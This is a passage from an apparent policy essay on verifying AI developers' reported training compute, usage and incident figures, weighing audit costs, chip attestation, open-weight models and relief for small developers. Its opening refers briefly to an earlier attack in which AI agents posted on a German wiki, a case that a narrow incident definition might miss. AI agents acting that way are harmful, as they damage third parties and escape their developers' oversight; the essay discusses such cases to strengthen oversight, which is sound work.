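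The proposed monitoring would address the failure that led to the attack, and OpenAI would have to comply with it too. But the company defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition probably wouldn't include the agents' posts on the German wiki.

The developers' lobbying also hasn't always made the rules stricter. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that pressure from the technology industry weakened SB 53. That looks more like companies reducing their own costs than trying to burden smaller rivals. Since motives are hard to establish, legislators would do better to ask whether each requirement makes a false report easier to detect and whether a small developer could comply with it.

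### Auditors, chip makers and cloud companies

Audit firms earn more when standards require more work. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the company's auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the regulator's changing demands, but the regulator's officials said the standard hadn't changed since 2007. Large audit firms could also gain from customers' preference for familiar names, as Google and Facebook did after the GDPR.

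Chip makers could benefit if regulators rely on remote attestation. A developer using Nvidia's newest chips could produce signed evidence fairly cheaply, while one using a rival's chips might have to pay for inspections. Cloud companies that own such hardware could sell the evidence along with the computing. This would help small developers that rent chips, but make it harder for them to leave their provider, which in some cases develops competing models. Regulators could limit both problems by specifying what the evidence must prove and accepting it from any chip maker or cloud company that meets the specification.

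### Open-weight developers

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run, which makes some figures easier to verify. Outsiders can count the parameters, one of the two quantities in the short formula for training compute, so they would soon detect an exaggerated claim about the model's size. If the developer also publishes its data, code and checkpoints, outsiders can recompute part of the training without a secure facility.

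Usage is much harder to measure, because the developer can't see what happens on other people's computers. If a rule demanded a total number of users, the developer would have to guess. It should instead report the users of any service it runs and list downloads separately. The developer also can't search other people's logs for incidents, so its duty should cover its own tests and service and the complaints it receives.

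A company that gives its model away may have too little revenue for the Illinois audit to apply, even if it trained the model with far more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU AI Act likewise exempts free and open-source models from the technical documentation that contains the compute figure, unless they pose systemic risk. Yet nobody can recall published weights if a safety claim proves false, so the most useful time to check is before release. At 1.3% of the training compute, testing the records of a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $1.8 million. A public grant could pay for this if the developer can't.

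### Reducing the burden on small developers

| Remedy | What a small developer saves | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | The whole cost | Checks on small companies with dangerous models |
| Phased duties | The cost in the early years | Checks during rapid growth |
| Lighter assurance | Much of the detailed testing | Protection against careful lies |
| Public funding or a levy | Most of the auditor's fee | Little, if the money is secure |
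| Shared tools | Software and legal work | Resilience, since one flaw affects everyone |
| Random audits | The fee in most years | Deterrence |

The Securities and Exchange Commission's latest proposal would use a high size threshold to reduce the cost of verification. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026) explains that only companies with a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years would need an auditor's opinion on their controls. According to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*, 26.7% of companies would be newly exempt. The 19.2% still fully covered would account for 93.5% of all public float, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*.

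That trade-off suits investors, because their potential losses roughly follow the value of the shares. The danger from an AI model doesn't depend on its developer's revenue in the same way. A regulator could therefore use compute to decide who must keep records and report, and revenue to decide who must pay for an audit. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would also have adjusted duties to a developer's size, according to Shumaker.

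Verification duties could be phased in, as they are for young public companies, which can go up to five years without an auditor's opinion on their financial controls. In GAO's figures for 2014 to 2016, an average of 4.0% of these companies a year corrected material errors in their accounts, compared with 1.5% of the largest companies. Inexperience may explain much of the difference. Five years would be far too long for AI, because frontier training compute would grow about a thousandfold over that period if it doubles every six months. A one-year delay would give developers time to hire staff while compute grew fourfold.

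Some evidence suggests that small companies can report more accurately without a full audit of their controls. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* examined companies worth less than $150 million. After managers at companies exempt from the audit were required to assess their own controls, the likelihood of material misstatements fell by more than at companies that already had an auditor's opinion. But a manager's assessment offers little protection if the manager lies. For AI, limited assurance would be appropriate for most of a small developer's figures, and the stricter standard of reasonable assurance for any compute or revenue figure close to a legal threshold.

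A levy on developers in proportion to their revenue would remove most of the unfairness in the opening example. Auditing both developers costs $20 million, and their combined revenue is $50.5 billion, so the levy would be about 0.04% of revenue. The smaller company would pay $198,000 and the larger one $19.8 million. The larger company would be subsidising a competitor, but it would also benefit if that competitor could no longer file false reports. Developers would also no longer pay their auditors directly.

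Every developer needs a register of runs, a way to hash its logs and a standard form for its compute total. A public body could pay to develop these tools once and publish the code. Small developers should help to test them. Otherwise, the largest companies may design the tools around their own systems.

If an audit exposes a false filing half the time, yearly audits and a $100 million fine are enough to deter a lie worth $50 million to the developer. If audits are random and reach each developer only one year in four on average, the fine has to be $400 million, which is 80% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. A company that size might go bankrupt before it could pay, which would weaken the deterrent. Auditors could make up for some of this by also examining earlier years, but only if the records still exist and nobody has altered them.

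A regulator should require small developers to keep their logs and submit daily hashes, starting with their first large training run, even if it postpones other requirements for them. This costs very little, and if they don't do it, no later audit can recreate the evidence.
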